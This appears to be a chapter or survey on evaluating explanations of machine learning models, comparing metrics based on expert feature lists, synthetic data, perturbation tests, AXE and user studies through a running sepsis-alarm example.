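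The paper's prediction that unfaithful explanations of an ordinary model will score low is too confident. The paper itself notes that even an edge detector would do well on such a metric, so a high score is weak evidence of faithfulness even when the model uses the right features.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, argue that comparing explanations with human reasons seems natural because researchers carry the practice over from prediction. (This Jin is not the Jin of the FIX benchmark.) If a model's task is to label images as people do, human labels are the right standard. An explanation method has a different task, which is to reveal the model's decision process. It is like a telescope, which would be useless if it simply showed astronomers what they expected to see.

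They also point out that a match between an explanation and human reasons depends on both what the model has learned and how the explanation method describes it. Training the model to match human reasons may improve the model, but it doesn't change the explanation method. A developer who keeps the model and picks whichever explanation method matches best will get more convincing explanations for both right and wrong predictions. Jin, Li and Hamarneh call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction "misleading", and they found this side effect in an analysis of 16 methods. Their argument assumes that all the methods being compared are reasonably faithful, so proving faithfulness first would not remove the problem. Plausibility is still a common measure. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation in the review by Nauta and colleagues, 68 used it.

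The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* argues that an explanation method that learns from human explanations would be another predictive model, with no guarantee that it describes how the model being explained reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg raise the same concern about text generators trained on human-written explanations. In the sepsis hospital, a generator could print "temperature, heart rate and lactate" under every alarm and always match the specialist's list, without any connection to the model that raised the alarm.

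### Two experiments with unusual models

Wang and Wang tested the objection on the Pointing Game, which checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the region annotators marked. They drew boxes around handwritten digits and trained a sparse linear model, in which most weights are zero, to recognise the digits. In such a model, a pixel's contribution to a class score is its value times its weight, so the explanation is exact. The model classified 79.51% of the digits correctly and scored 100% on the Pointing Game.

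They then changed the weight of the top left pixel so that it contributed more than any other pixel to the score of every class. The explanation was still exact and accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the Pointing Game score fell to 0%.

Accuracy did not change because the corner pixel adds the same amount to every class's score. An image that scored 5 as a seven and 3 as a one, for example, might now score 15 and 13. The demonstration is therefore less damaging than it looks. The pixel does not affect which class the model chooses, so an explanation of why it answered "seven" rather than "one" would leave the pixel out. The ward code is a harder case for the metric because it affects whether the alarm goes off.

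A second experiment used untrained neural networks with random weights. For each photograph, Wang and Wang computed an imperceptible change that pushed the network towards the correct label, the reverse of an adversarial attack. An untrained VGG-16 network classified 0.1% of the original photographs correctly and 99.96% of the altered ones. A trained VGG-16 network classified 72.2% of the originals correctly.

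Grad-CAM, a method that produces heatmaps, highlighted the objects precisely for the trained network but not for the untrained one. The untrained network owed its correct answers to invisible changes, so it had no particular reason to rely on the objects, though an observer would conclude from its heatmaps that Grad-CAM had failed. Wang and Wang say only that these odd heatmaps may be faithful, and they have no independent check. The experiment does establish that high accuracy is possible without the features that people would use.

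### Whether T-FIX avoids the problem

T-FIX filters out ungrounded and irrelevant claims, so it seems better protected than an overlap score, but its score depends only on the explanation, the input, the prediction and the experts' criteria. Two language models that give the same answer and explanation for the same patient therefore get the same score, even if they arrived at the answer differently.

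The filter catches invented evidence, but it can pass a claim that is true of the patient even if the model didn't use that fact. Suppose the record shows a lactate level of 4 mmol/L and the explanation cites it as a reason for predicting sepsis. The claim passes both checks even if the model would have made the same prediction with a normal lactate level. The evaluator can judge whether lactate is a plausible reason to predict sepsis, but not whether the model relied on it. A researcher would have to change the lactate value and run the model again to find out, and T-FIX doesn't include that test.

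Havaldar and colleagues define expert alignment in terms of an explanation's "stated claims" and treat faithfulness as a separate and necessary quality. This accurately describes what they measure. Elsewhere they go further, presenting the problem as evaluating whether a language model "thinks like an expert" and suggesting that explanations with low alignment may rely on spurious features.

In one paper's opening example, two models predict a high risk of sepsis. One cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, while the other cites a high temperature, a raised heart rate and the SIRS criteria. The second explanation is better clinical writing, but either model may have used features its explanation leaves out, such as temperature for the first and age for the second.

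### Experts who disagree

A single specialist's list also hides how much the result depends on the choice of specialist. Suppose that three specialists each select features for the sepsis alarm, and that the third accepts ward code. The evaluator can use one list, keep the features that at least two specialists chose, or keep every feature that anyone chose:

| Reference | Features | IoU of explanation A | IoU of explanation B |
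|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | Temperature, heart rate, lactate | 1 | 1/4 |
| Specialist 2 | Heart rate, lactate | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Specialist 3 | Lactate, ward code | 1/4 | 1 |
| Majority | Heart rate, lactate | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Any specialist | Temperature, heart rate, lactate, ward code | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Explanation A scores higher on four of the five references, and explanation B matches the fifth perfectly. The majority list does not reflect the third specialist's view at all.

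In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of disagreement in hate speech detection. They used two existing datasets in which annotators had labelled each text and marked the words that justified the label. The table gives the annotators' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Dataset | Texts | Annotators per text | Agreement on labels | Agreement on words |
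|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 20,000 English posts from Twitter and Gab | 3 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments about politicians | 2 experts | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Agreement was higher in the dataset annotated by experts, but expertise may not be the reason, since their task was also easier. They sorted comments into offensive and not offensive, while the HateXplain annotators had to separate normal, offensive and hateful posts. Even the two experts agreed less about the words than about the label, so people can choose the same label for different reasons.

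Muscato and colleagues then trained language models to focus their attention on the marked words, and varied how they combined the annotators' selections. The versions included words marked by a majority, words marked by any annotator, randomly sampled words, and weights based on how many annotators marked each word. They compared the resulting attention with the human selections in several ways. One score, based on IoU, uses a cutoff to decide which words count as selected by the model. Another, AUPRC, measures how well the model's attention ranks the human-selected words above the others, without relying on a single cutoff.

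On HateXplain, the IoU-based score and AUPRC ranked some models in opposite orders. With one training method, the version trained on words marked by a majority of annotators had an IoU-based score of 0.14 and an AUPRC of 0.75, while the version trained on words marked by any annotator had 0.50 and 0.24. Both scores are meant to measure agreement with people, so a researcher could report either version as the more plausible one.

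With a second training method, the version trained on randomly sampled words had an IoU-based score of 0.56, about the same as the 0.54 for the version trained on the majority's words. Small differences like this one mean little, because the researchers ran each set-up with only one random seed. On the Portuguese comments, the version trained on the majority's words scored far higher than the one trained on random words (0.72 against 0.37).

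On HateXplain, the model with the 0.14 score lost the most confidence when the researchers removed the words it attended to, which suggests that it relied on them. On the Portuguese comments, the model with the best IoU-based score also lost the most confidence. Agreement with annotators therefore went together with reliance on the marked words in the Portuguese data but not in HateXplain.

It is uncertain whether experts on sepsis disagree as much as annotators of hate speech, because judgements of offensiveness depend on a person's background and values. The experts who worked on T-FIX reached a consensus within each field, although they all started from a draft. T-FIX lets users swap the criteria, so experts do not have to agree, but two hospitals with different criteria could rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Muscato and colleagues recommend keeping the disagreement in the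 reference. In the sepsis example, lactate would have a weight of 1, heart rate 2/3, and temperature and ward code 1/3 each. These weights represent the specialists better, but they contain no information about the model.

### Signals that experts do not know

Unlike a feature that experts disagree about, a signal that no expert knows about appears on no expert's list. Suppose a given lactate level is more dangerous at some hours of the day than at others, and a model has learned this before any specialist has. A faithful explanation would name lactate and the time of the blood test. Its IoU with the first specialist's list would be 1/4, the same as for explanation B, which includes the ward code. The score therefore would not distinguish a medical discovery from a shortcut based on the patient's ward.

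*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes an experiment with leaves that comes close to a documented case. Participants who could not at first tell the types of leaf apart studied images together with a model's predictions and heatmaps of the regions that influenced those predictions. They then classified new leaves themselves. Heatmaps from several methods helped them, and those from SmoothGrad helped most consistently. The participants learned cues from the model that they could not have listed beforehand.

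A botanist might already have known those cues, so the experiment does not show that the model went beyond expert knowledge. To show that, researchers would need evidence that the model uses a feature unfamiliar to experts, and independent evidence that the feature matters in the world.

*Position: XAI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* reviews results in which popular explanation methods systematically gave importance to features that are independent of what the model was predicting, and concludes that this limits the methods' use for scientific discovery. An unfamiliar feature in an explanation may therefore be an artefact of the method, so it is reasonable for an expert to distrust it. But if explanations are scored against a fixed list of the expert's features, an unfamiliar feature lowers the score whether or not anyone investigates it.

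### What a low score can still do

Wang and Wang agree that a mismatch between an explanation and human knowledge is worth finding, but they think it should count against the model rather than the explanation. In their view, the purpose of explanations is to expose such mismatches. *Evaluating Explainability* describes a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the medical image. A heatmap that highlights this information describes the flawed classifier correctly but scores low against an outline of the tumour. A developer who investigates the low score will find the flaw. In the sepsis hospital, someone who investigated B's score of 1/4 would likewise find the ward code.

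This defence works only for low scores. Explanation A would have scored 1 without revealing the ward code, so the model still needs inspecting when the score is high. The defence also depends on explanations revealing the model's flaws, and the evidence on that is mixed. Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite one study of five image tasks in which explanations only sometimes identified a spurious signal reliably. In another, on chest X-rays of enlarged hearts, only two of six methods were highly sensitive to a misleading signal the researchers knew about.

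Another defence starts from Havaldar and colleagues' argument that expert users need reasons they can check. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) includes this among the clinical uses of explanations, with doctors judging how plausible an explanation is to check the model's decision and spot its errors.

The defence is strongest if the explanation is an argument for the answer rather than a description of how the model reached it. A high lactate level is a reason to suspect sepsis whether or not the model used it, and a specialist can check that reason without knowing anything about the model. But this check only shows whether there is a good case for sepsis, not whether the model will keep working after the hospital rearranges its wards.

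Judging whether an explanation is plausible can help people catch a model's errors only if explanations of wrong answers look less plausible than explanations of right ones. Jin, Li and Hamarneh prove that if plausibility is independent of whether the model is right, a person who uses it to decide whether to accept the model's advice cannot be more accurate than the better of the person and the model working alone.

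Suppose that the model is right in 80% of cases and a physician in 70%, and that the physician accepts 60% of the model's answers whether they are right or wrong. If the physician is right as often as usual in the remaining cases, their joint accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%. This is a weighted average of 80% and 70%, so it can never exceed 80%. Now suppose that implausible explanations help the physician spot some of the wrong answers, and the physician accepts 95% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. The accepted right answers make up 76% of all cases. The physician rejects the model's answer in another 18% of cases and decides those alone, getting 70% of them right, which brings the joint accuracy to nearly 89%.

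Existing explanation methods seem closer to the first situation. Jin, Li and Hamarneh report that, in their earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, plausibility did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions. On a brain tumour grading task, plausibility had a low to moderate correlation with the quality of the model's decision, around 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 methods. T-FIX scores were also mostly unrelated to accuracy. Experts may well need reasons they can check, but so far the model is only slightly more likely to be right when its reasons pass that check.

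Some researchers defend plausibility by arguing that people cannot understand an explanation without it. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. Dembinsky and colleagues list plausibility as a desirable property because it makes explanations easier to interpret and accept.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh respond with a counterexample about a model that distinguishes bees from flies. A heatmap that highlights a flower puzzles the viewer. If the explanation also describes the flower in text, the viewer understands that the model took it as a sign of a bee, even though a flower is a poor basis for identifying an insect. Familiar features make an explanation easier to follow, but a clearer format can do the same for unfamiliar ones such as ward code.

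### Synthetic data with a known rule

Researchers who generate their own data know the rule behind every label, so they don't need to rely on experts. Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, show why this is useful. They trained a standard classifier to recognise poisonous mushrooms and used LIME and SHAP to pick the most important feature for each of the 3,916 poisonous specimens in the dataset. The two methods disagreed on 1,527 of them (39%), and there was no way to tell from the mushroom data which method was right.

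Their benchmark therefore uses strings of symbols generated by a formal grammar. In one of their examples, each string has four pairs of binary digits, and its label is positive if the same pair occurs more than twice. The string 11000000 is positive because 00 occurs three times, so the reference explanation is the last six digits. The explanation method names as many digits as the reference contains, and its score is the share of them that belong to the reference. The position of the repeated pair varies between strings, so a classifier cannot succeed by looking at one fixed position.

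Yalcin and colleagues found that SHAP scored higher than LIME, and that scores were lower for more complex grammars and higher for more accurate classifiers. They scored only the positive strings that the classifier labelled correctly, to separate the quality of the explanation from that of the classifier.

A correct prediction does not show that the model used the expert's features. DFKI notes that all scoring against such features assumes that a model with accurate predictions follows the intended rationale. Yalcin and colleagues prove that their reference explanations are correct for the labels, since any string in the dataset that contains the reference digits is positive. They do not prove that the classifier uses those digits.

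In their example, a classifier could always be right about a string without using the reference digits. In this grammar, a pair is either a double (00 or 11) or mixed (01 or 10). Either both halves of the string have two pairs of the same type, or both have one pair of each type. The first half of 11000000 has two doubles, so the second half must also have two pairs of the same type. The third pair is 00, so the fourth must be a double, and since it starts with 0, it must be 00. The eighth digit therefore adds no information once the other seven are known.

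A classifier could learn to ignore the eighth digit. A faithful explanation of this classifier would also omit that digit, so at most five of the six digits it names could be in the reference. An unfaithful explanation that named the last six digits would get a perfect score. Testing the classifier on more strings from the grammar would not reveal whether it ignores the eighth digit, because that digit is redundant whenever the first seven are 1100000.

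A model can ignore the expert's features because ordinary training depends only on inputs and labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* explains that nothing in such training prevents a model from using a cue that merely correlates with the label, such as a highway in the background of car photographs. A synthetic dataset can contain such cues without its designer noticing.

A perfect model may even need a feature that by itself carries no information about the label. Suppose that a laboratory device adds a random offset to each lactate reading and records the offset separately, and that the sepsis label depends only on the true lactate level. The best model subtracts the offset from the reading, so it relies on the offset. By the standard of *Position*, an explanation that gives importance to the offset is wrong. That standard suits a scientist who wants to learn about sepsis, but an engineer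 who wants to know what the model does needs an explanation that includes the offset.

The designer of a synthetic benchmark can close this gap by writing the model as well as the data. Wang and Wang came close with their linear model, because they could read each pixel's contribution directly from the weights. But such models are much simpler than the networks people need explained, and a method that describes a linear model correctly may still fail on a deep one.

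## Scoring an explanation against the model itself

Few researchers can write the model they want to explain, but most can run it on inputs they choose, which lets them test an explanation against the model without asking an expert or a receiver.

If the evaluator in the sepsis hospital somehow knew that the model relies on lactate and ward code, these two inputs could replace the specialist's list as the reference set:

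| Explanation | Precision against the specialist's list | IoU against the specialist's list | Precision against the model's features | IoU against the model's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: temperature, heart rate, lactate | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| B: lactate, ward code | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas are the same, but the ranking reverses. In practice nobody has a list of the features a deep network uses, so the evaluator has to infer them from how the output changes when the inputs change.

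### Sufficiency and necessity

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if the model still makes the prediction with only those features. It is necessary if the model no longer makes the prediction without them. Let f(x) be the model's score for input x, and let T be the k features that an explanation ranks highest. Two scores follow:

- Sufficiency is f(x) − f(x with only T kept). A lower value is better, because it means that the features in T almost reproduce the original score.
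- Comprehensiveness is f(x) − f(x with T removed). A higher value is better, because it means that the model needed those features.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits DeYoung and colleagues with codifying this pair. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the second score "sensitivity".

Suppose the sepsis model gives a patient a risk score of 0.75. "Removing" an input means replacing it with a typical patient's value. The score falls to 0.45 without lactate, to 0.50 without ward code, and to 0.20 without both. Removing the other three inputs does not change the score.

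| Explanation | Score with only its features | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without its features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

B does better on both tests, although it names fewer features. An explanation that listed all five inputs would do as well as B, so comparisons are fair only between lists of similar length. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes how Dabkowski and Gal instead look for the smallest region that preserves a prediction and the smallest region whose removal destroys it.

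The two tests can give different results. Suppose that another model raises the alarm if either lactate or ward code is high, and that both are high for this patient. Lactate alone is then sufficient but not necessary, because the ward code would set off the alarm without it. An explanation that named only lactate would pass the first test and fail the second, so evaluators usually report both.

To avoid fixing k, an evaluator can remove the features one at a time, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and plot the model's score after each step. If an explanation ranks lactate first and ward code second, the sepsis model's score falls from 0.75 to 0.45 to 0.20 and stays there. The area under this "deletion" curve is small when the ranking is good. An "insertion" curve starts with all features removed and restores them in the same order, so a large area indicates a good ranking.

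### Weighing the attributions

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; first version 2023) gives an example with three features. One method assigns them attributions of 1, 2 and 3, and another assigns 1, 1.1 and 100. Both methods get the same deletion score, even though only the second gives the third feature a far larger attribution than the others.

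Li and colleagues therefore define two measures that take the size of the attributions into account. Let E be the features with a positive attribution and U the features that carry information the model uses:

- Soundness is the attribution on features in both E and U, divided by the attribution on all features in E.
- Completeness is the predictive information in features in both E and U, divided by the predictive information in all features in U.

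Soundness and completeness are weighted versions of precision and recall, with the model as the standard. Suppose explanation A spreads its attribution evenly over its three features, and lactate and ward code carry predictive information in the ratio 0.30 to 0.25. A's soundness is 1/3, and its completeness is 0.30 / 0.55, or about 0.55. Explanation B scores 1 on both.

Nobody can read U or the predictive information directly from a deep network. Li and colleagues assume that if a model performs better with one set of features than with another, the better set contains more of the information it uses. They then estimate soundness in four steps:

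1. Remove all the features from every input in a dataset.
2. Restore them in batches, starting with the highest attributions, and measure the model's accuracy after each batch.
3. Count a batch as uninformative if it raises accuracy by less than a chosen threshold.
4. Stop at a chosen level of accuracy and calculate the share of the restored attribution that lies on informative batches.

To assess completeness, they remove every feature whose attribution exceeds a threshold and measure how far accuracy falls. A larger fall means a more complete explanation. The procedure ranks explanation methods but does not calculate the ratio in the definition.

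In one experiment, Li and colleagues altered the heatmaps for a trained VGG-16 network, changing the attribution values a lot while largely preserving their order. The deletion curves for two alterations overlapped, but the soundness and completeness measures distinguished the two alterations.

One of the estimates' two weaknesses, which the paper acknowledges, is that some features contribute more in combination with others. If a model subtracts a known offset from a lactate reading, restoring the offset before the reading adds no accuracy, so the procedure counts the offset as uninformative. Restoring features in batches reduces this problem but does not remove it.

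The procedure also measures accuracy against the correct labels rather than the model's own output. Suppose the hospital rearranges its wards and the old link between ward code and sepsis disappears. The model still relies on the ward code, but restoring it no longer raises accuracy. Explanation B would lose soundness for correctly reporting a feature that now causes the model to make errors.

### Avoiding artificial inputs

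Removing features can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a patient with a typical lactate level but every other sign of severe shock. The model's output for such a patient may not reflect how it behaves on real patients.

Remove and Retrain (ROAR) deals with this by training a new model on data from which the features are missing. If the explanation found the important features, the new model should be much less accurate. Li and colleagues tested this on small photographs by removing 70% of the pixels in two ways. When they removed a central region, the retrained model's accuracy was below 70%. When they removed the centre and a small region at the edge that varied with the class, accuracy was 88%, because the retrained model learned to infer the class from the pattern of missing pixels. Retraining also means that the evaluator is testing a different model from the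 one that needs explaining.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid both artificial inputs and retraining of the original model. Their metric, AXE, measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's output for real cases. For each case, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Keep the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
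2. Find the k other cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Record whether the prediction matches the model's actual output.

The AXE score is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the model's output. A match counts even if the model was wrong about the patient.

With n = 2 and k = 5, explanation B leads the evaluator to five patients with similar lactate levels on the same ward. The model probably raised the alarm for all of them, so the prediction is correct. If explanation A ranks temperature and heart rate highest, the five patients most similar on those inputs may have different lactate levels and come from different wards. If the model raised the alarm for only two of them, the majority prediction is no alarm, which is wrong.

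Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on "fairwashing", in which a developer hides a discriminatory model's behaviour from the explanation method. The test models used only a protected attribute, such as race, for real cases, but behaved differently on artificial inputs, which caused LIME or SHAP to report a harmless feature as the most important. The researchers then compared hand-made explanations that named the protected attribute with ones that named a harmless feature. AXE scored the truthful explanations higher in all ten set-ups, across three datasets. A metric that perturbs the features ranked as important failed in three set-ups, and one that perturbs the features ranked as unimportant failed in seven.

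This was an easy case for AXE because each model's output depended on a single feature, so nearest neighbours on that feature could predict the output almost perfectly. The truthful explanations scored between 0.955 and 1. A model that combines dozens of inputs would be a harder test.

AXE also cannot distinguish between two models that make the same predictions on the dataset but rely on different features. It uses only those predictions, so any given explanation gets the same score for both models. Suppose each ward draws blood at its own fixed hour. A model that uses ward code and one that uses the time of the blood test could then agree on every patient, and AXE could not show which feature either model uses. Finding out would require changing the ward code but not the time, which creates a patient who could not exist in that hospital. Rawal and colleagues exclude such tests on principle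 because they want evaluation to depend only on how the model behaves on realistic data. However, if the hospital changed its schedule, the two models could start to make different predictions.

### Testing the metrics on damaged explanations

Metrics with a plausible rationale, such as perturbation tests and AXE, can still rank explanations badly. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested six metrics by deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether each metric rated the undamaged version as better.

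One of the six, their own, uses an explanation to rebuild the model's predictions and measures how closely the rebuilt predictions match the originals. For methods such as SHAP, the evaluator plots each feature's attributions against its values and averages them into a curve. For a new case, the evaluator reads one number from each curve and adds these numbers to a constant. If the curves for the sepsis model give 0.30 for a patient's lactate and 0.25 for the ward code, and the constant is 0.20, the rebuilt prediction is 0.75. Only the constant is fitted to the model's output, so a close match has to come from the explanation. The procedure is an automated version of a simulation task.

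The researchers damaged the curves in four ways. For three, they added random noise at 0.5, 1 and 2 times the standard deviation of the curve's values. For the fourth, they shuffled each curve, which kept the same effects but assigned them to the wrong feature values. A shuffled lactate curve might show a normal level as dangerous and a high level as safe.

The study covered 13 datasets, four types of model, four explanation methods and 20 random splits of each dataset. The table shows how often each metric preferred the intact explanation, where 0.5 is chance:

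| Metric | What it measures | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether attributions track the change in output when features are replaced | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Selbæk and Hammer's metric | How well the explanation rebuilds the model's output | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
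| Infidelity | How far attributions mispredict the effect of small random changes | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | How concentrated the attributions are | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity | How evenly the attributions are spread, with less spread counted as better | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

Sparseness and complexity gave the damaged explanation the better score about two times in three. Both measure only how concentrated an explanation is, and an explanation can put nearly all its weight on one feature that the model ignores. According to Selbæk and Hammer, noise tends to inflate the attribution of an arbitrary feature, which makes the attributions more concentrated and improves both scores.

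Infidelity worked well under strong noise but usually scored the shuffled explanation as better. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because it mostly tests the size of the attributions, which shuffling does not change. They do not claim that their own metric is the best. It scored slightly below faithfulness correlation, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.371).

Max-sensitivity's high score does not show that it measures faithfulness. Noise and shuffling make a curve jagged, so a small change in the input produces a large change in the explanation. An explanation that gave the same three numbers for every patient would be perfectly stable, so it would do very well on this metric whatever the model did. The test included no explanation that, like Explanation A, was smooth but false.

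An explanation can also score low on Selbæk and Hammer's own metric without being bad. The rebuilt prediction is a sum of separate effects, so it cannot reproduce an interaction, such as a ward code that matters only when lactate is high. The researchers prove that, when features are independent, adding up a model's average response to each feature gives the best possible sum of this kind. That sum's score is then a ceiling, which helps distinguish a poor explanation from a model that no such sum could describe. On real data, where features depend on one another, the ceiling often fails, and 48% of the results from methods other than the one used to calculate it exceeded it.

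### What the evaluator still chooses in advance

None of these metrics needs a list of the right features, but they all need settings. Perturbation tests need a replacement value for each removed feature, as SHAP and LIME do. Suppose the evaluator of the sepsis model replaces the ward code with the most common one, and the patient is already on that ward. The model's input then stays the same, so explanations A and B both get a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0, and the test no longer distinguishes them.

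This choice also affects real comparisons. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods on deletion and insertion depends heavily on the replacement. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, two methods were consistently the best on deletion, but their order depended on how the researchers replaced the removed parts of the scan. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of perturbation for this reason.

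The attributions themselves can also vary with the replacement value. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) reports that, on a dataset about homes, average Shapley values (the quantities SHAP estimates) differed substantially between replacements such as zero, the mean and values drawn from the training data. An explanation and its test can therefore rely on the same questionable replacement value.

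The number of features kept is another setting. In AXE, the evaluator chooses both n and k, but can also average over every n. Rawal and colleagues found that scores for several values of k broadly agreed. Selbæk and Hammer divided each feature's values into 20 bins to make their curves and acknowledge that they did not try other numbers of bins.

Tests that sample artificial cases near the original input also need a definition of "near". Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs "yes" whenever its first input is above zero and does not use its second. When both inputs equal 2, small changes to either leave the output the same, so a perturbation test cannot show which one matters. Changes large enough to cross zero reveal the first input's role, but they are more likely to produce unrealistic cases.

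The neighbourhood can even decide which explanation method wins. Many metrics measure how well the attributions predict the model's output in a sampled neighbourhood, so a method that minimises this error gets the best possible score by definition. With squared error and random Gaussian changes, Rawal and colleagues show, that method is LIME. With a particular weighting of samples in which some features take their average values, it is SHAP. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, conclude that such metrics favour particular explanation methods. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly in different ways.)

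Someone with technical expertise has to make these choices before scoring begins, so in a broad sense they are expert input given in advance. But the sepsis specialist decides which features ought to matter, while the evaluator decides how to probe the model, and the result still depends on what the model does. In the second hospital, whose model uses the specialist's features, the same perturbation test with the same settings would generally favour explanation A, whereas the scores against the specialist's list would not change.

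Tests against the model still depend partly on the evaluator's choices. Choosing a realistic replacement for a high lactate level requires some medical knowledge, and a replacement that rarely changes the ward code hides the code's influence almost as well as leaving it off a specialist's list. The replacement can also change what the test compares. Using a healthy patient's values tests why the alarm went off for this patient rather than for a healthy one, while using average values compares this patient with a typical one on the wards. Evaluators can expose most of these effects by repeating the test with other settings, and they should report any change in the ranking. By contrast, repeating an overlap score with another specialist's list only tests whether the specialists agree.

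### Rosenfeld's case against relying on user studies

If an explanation can be tested on the model, asking receivers about it may seem unnecessary. Rosenfeld (2021) argues a strong version of this position in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Many explanations come from a separate, simpler model and may not follow the original model's logic. Users' approval of such an explanation may have nothing to do with the system they are using. Rosenfeld also warns of confirmation bias in user studies, which researchers may design to confirm that a poor explanation works. He also cites a study of 3,800 participants in which more detailed explanations made performance worse.

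He proposes four measures of the explanation itself:

- D is the difference in performance between the opaque model and a transparent alternative. In his example, the opaque model is 99.5% accurate at finding cancer and the transparent one 95.5%, a difference of 4 percentage points.
- R is the number of rules in the explanation. If each rule after the first costs 0.005, an explanation with five rules incurs a penalty of 0.02.
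- F is the number of features used to build the explanation, with a similar penalty.
- S is the stability of the explanation when small changes are made to the data.

Rosenfeld is right that a favourable rating of an unfaithful explanation is poor evidence about the model. But his four measures are a weak substitute, because R, F and S don't measure whether the explanation is true. An explanation that gave "high lactate" as the only reason for every alarm would have one rule, one feature and perfect stability, even if the hospital's model ignored lactate.

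D involves the model only through its overall performance. Rosenfeld treats two models as equivalent if D is zero. Suppose two models each make a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 100 patients. Each is wrong about 5 patients, and they are never wrong about the same one. D is zero, yet the models disagree about 10 patients. The perturbation tests and AXE are better suited to his purpose because they check individual predictions.

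Rosenfeld also claims that the four measures cannot suffer from confirmation bias, but a researcher who chooses the penalties after seeing the results could still favour a preferred method. He suggests user studies to set the penalties and the acceptable difference in performance, so receivers would still have some influence over the standard.

Even a perfect test of faithfulness would not measure whether the receiver can use the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer concede that a method could scatter its content over forty features, score well on their metric and still be useless to a practitioner. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) separate "machine-side" failures, in which an explanation misrepresents the model, from "human-side" failures, in which users find it unsatisfactory or at odds with their own thinking. A program can detect machine-side failures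 without human feedback, but the researchers argue that detecting human-side failures requires it.

In the sepsis example, explanation B passes every test of faithfulness, but the nurse who reads "lactate, ward code" still has to decide within minutes whether to call a doctor. If she knows that the ward code only reflects past cases, she can give the alarm less weight and check the lactate level herself. If she mistakes it for a medical code, the faithful explanation may make her more confident in the alarm for a bad reason.

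## What receivers' ratings and task results measure

An evaluator can ask the nurse who answers the sepsis alarm what she thinks of an explanation, or give her a task and measure how well she does it after reading the explanation. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar on evaluation, Stumpf, Teso and Daly similarly distinguish between self-reported and observed understanding. They recommend measuring both, because comparing the two shows whether people understand a system as well as they think they do. People who overestimate their understanding may rely on the system too much, and those who underestimate it may rely on it too little.

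Observed understanding can come from several kinds of task:

| Measure | What the nurse does | What the evaluator compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | Reports how far she agrees with statements about the explanation | Nothing |
| Simulation task | Predicts whether the alarm will go off for a patient | The model's output |
| Error detection | Picks out the alarms she thinks are false | The patient's condition |
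| Decision task | Decides whether to call the doctor | The patient's condition |

Simulation and error-detection tasks have different correct answers when the model is wrong. If the model is about to raise a false alarm, the nurse should predict "alarm" in a simulation task but reject it in an error-detection task.

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 user studies. They note that most evaluations focus on understanding, trust and performance, and that researchers have not agreed on definitions. A reported improvement in "understanding" may therefore be based on either what people said or what they could do.

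### Hoffman's satisfaction scale

Hoffman and colleagues proposed a satisfaction questionnaire with eight statements, which users rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The statements cover the explanation's detail, completeness and usefulness, whether it is satisfying, and whether it lets the user judge when to trust the system.

The researchers began with nine statements based on psychological studies of explanation and trust. At a meeting of XAI researchers organised by DARPA, a US defence research agency, 35 practitioners classified each statement as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. A statement passed if more than half of them considered it essential or useful. This threshold is lenient, since a statement could pass even if no one considered it essential.

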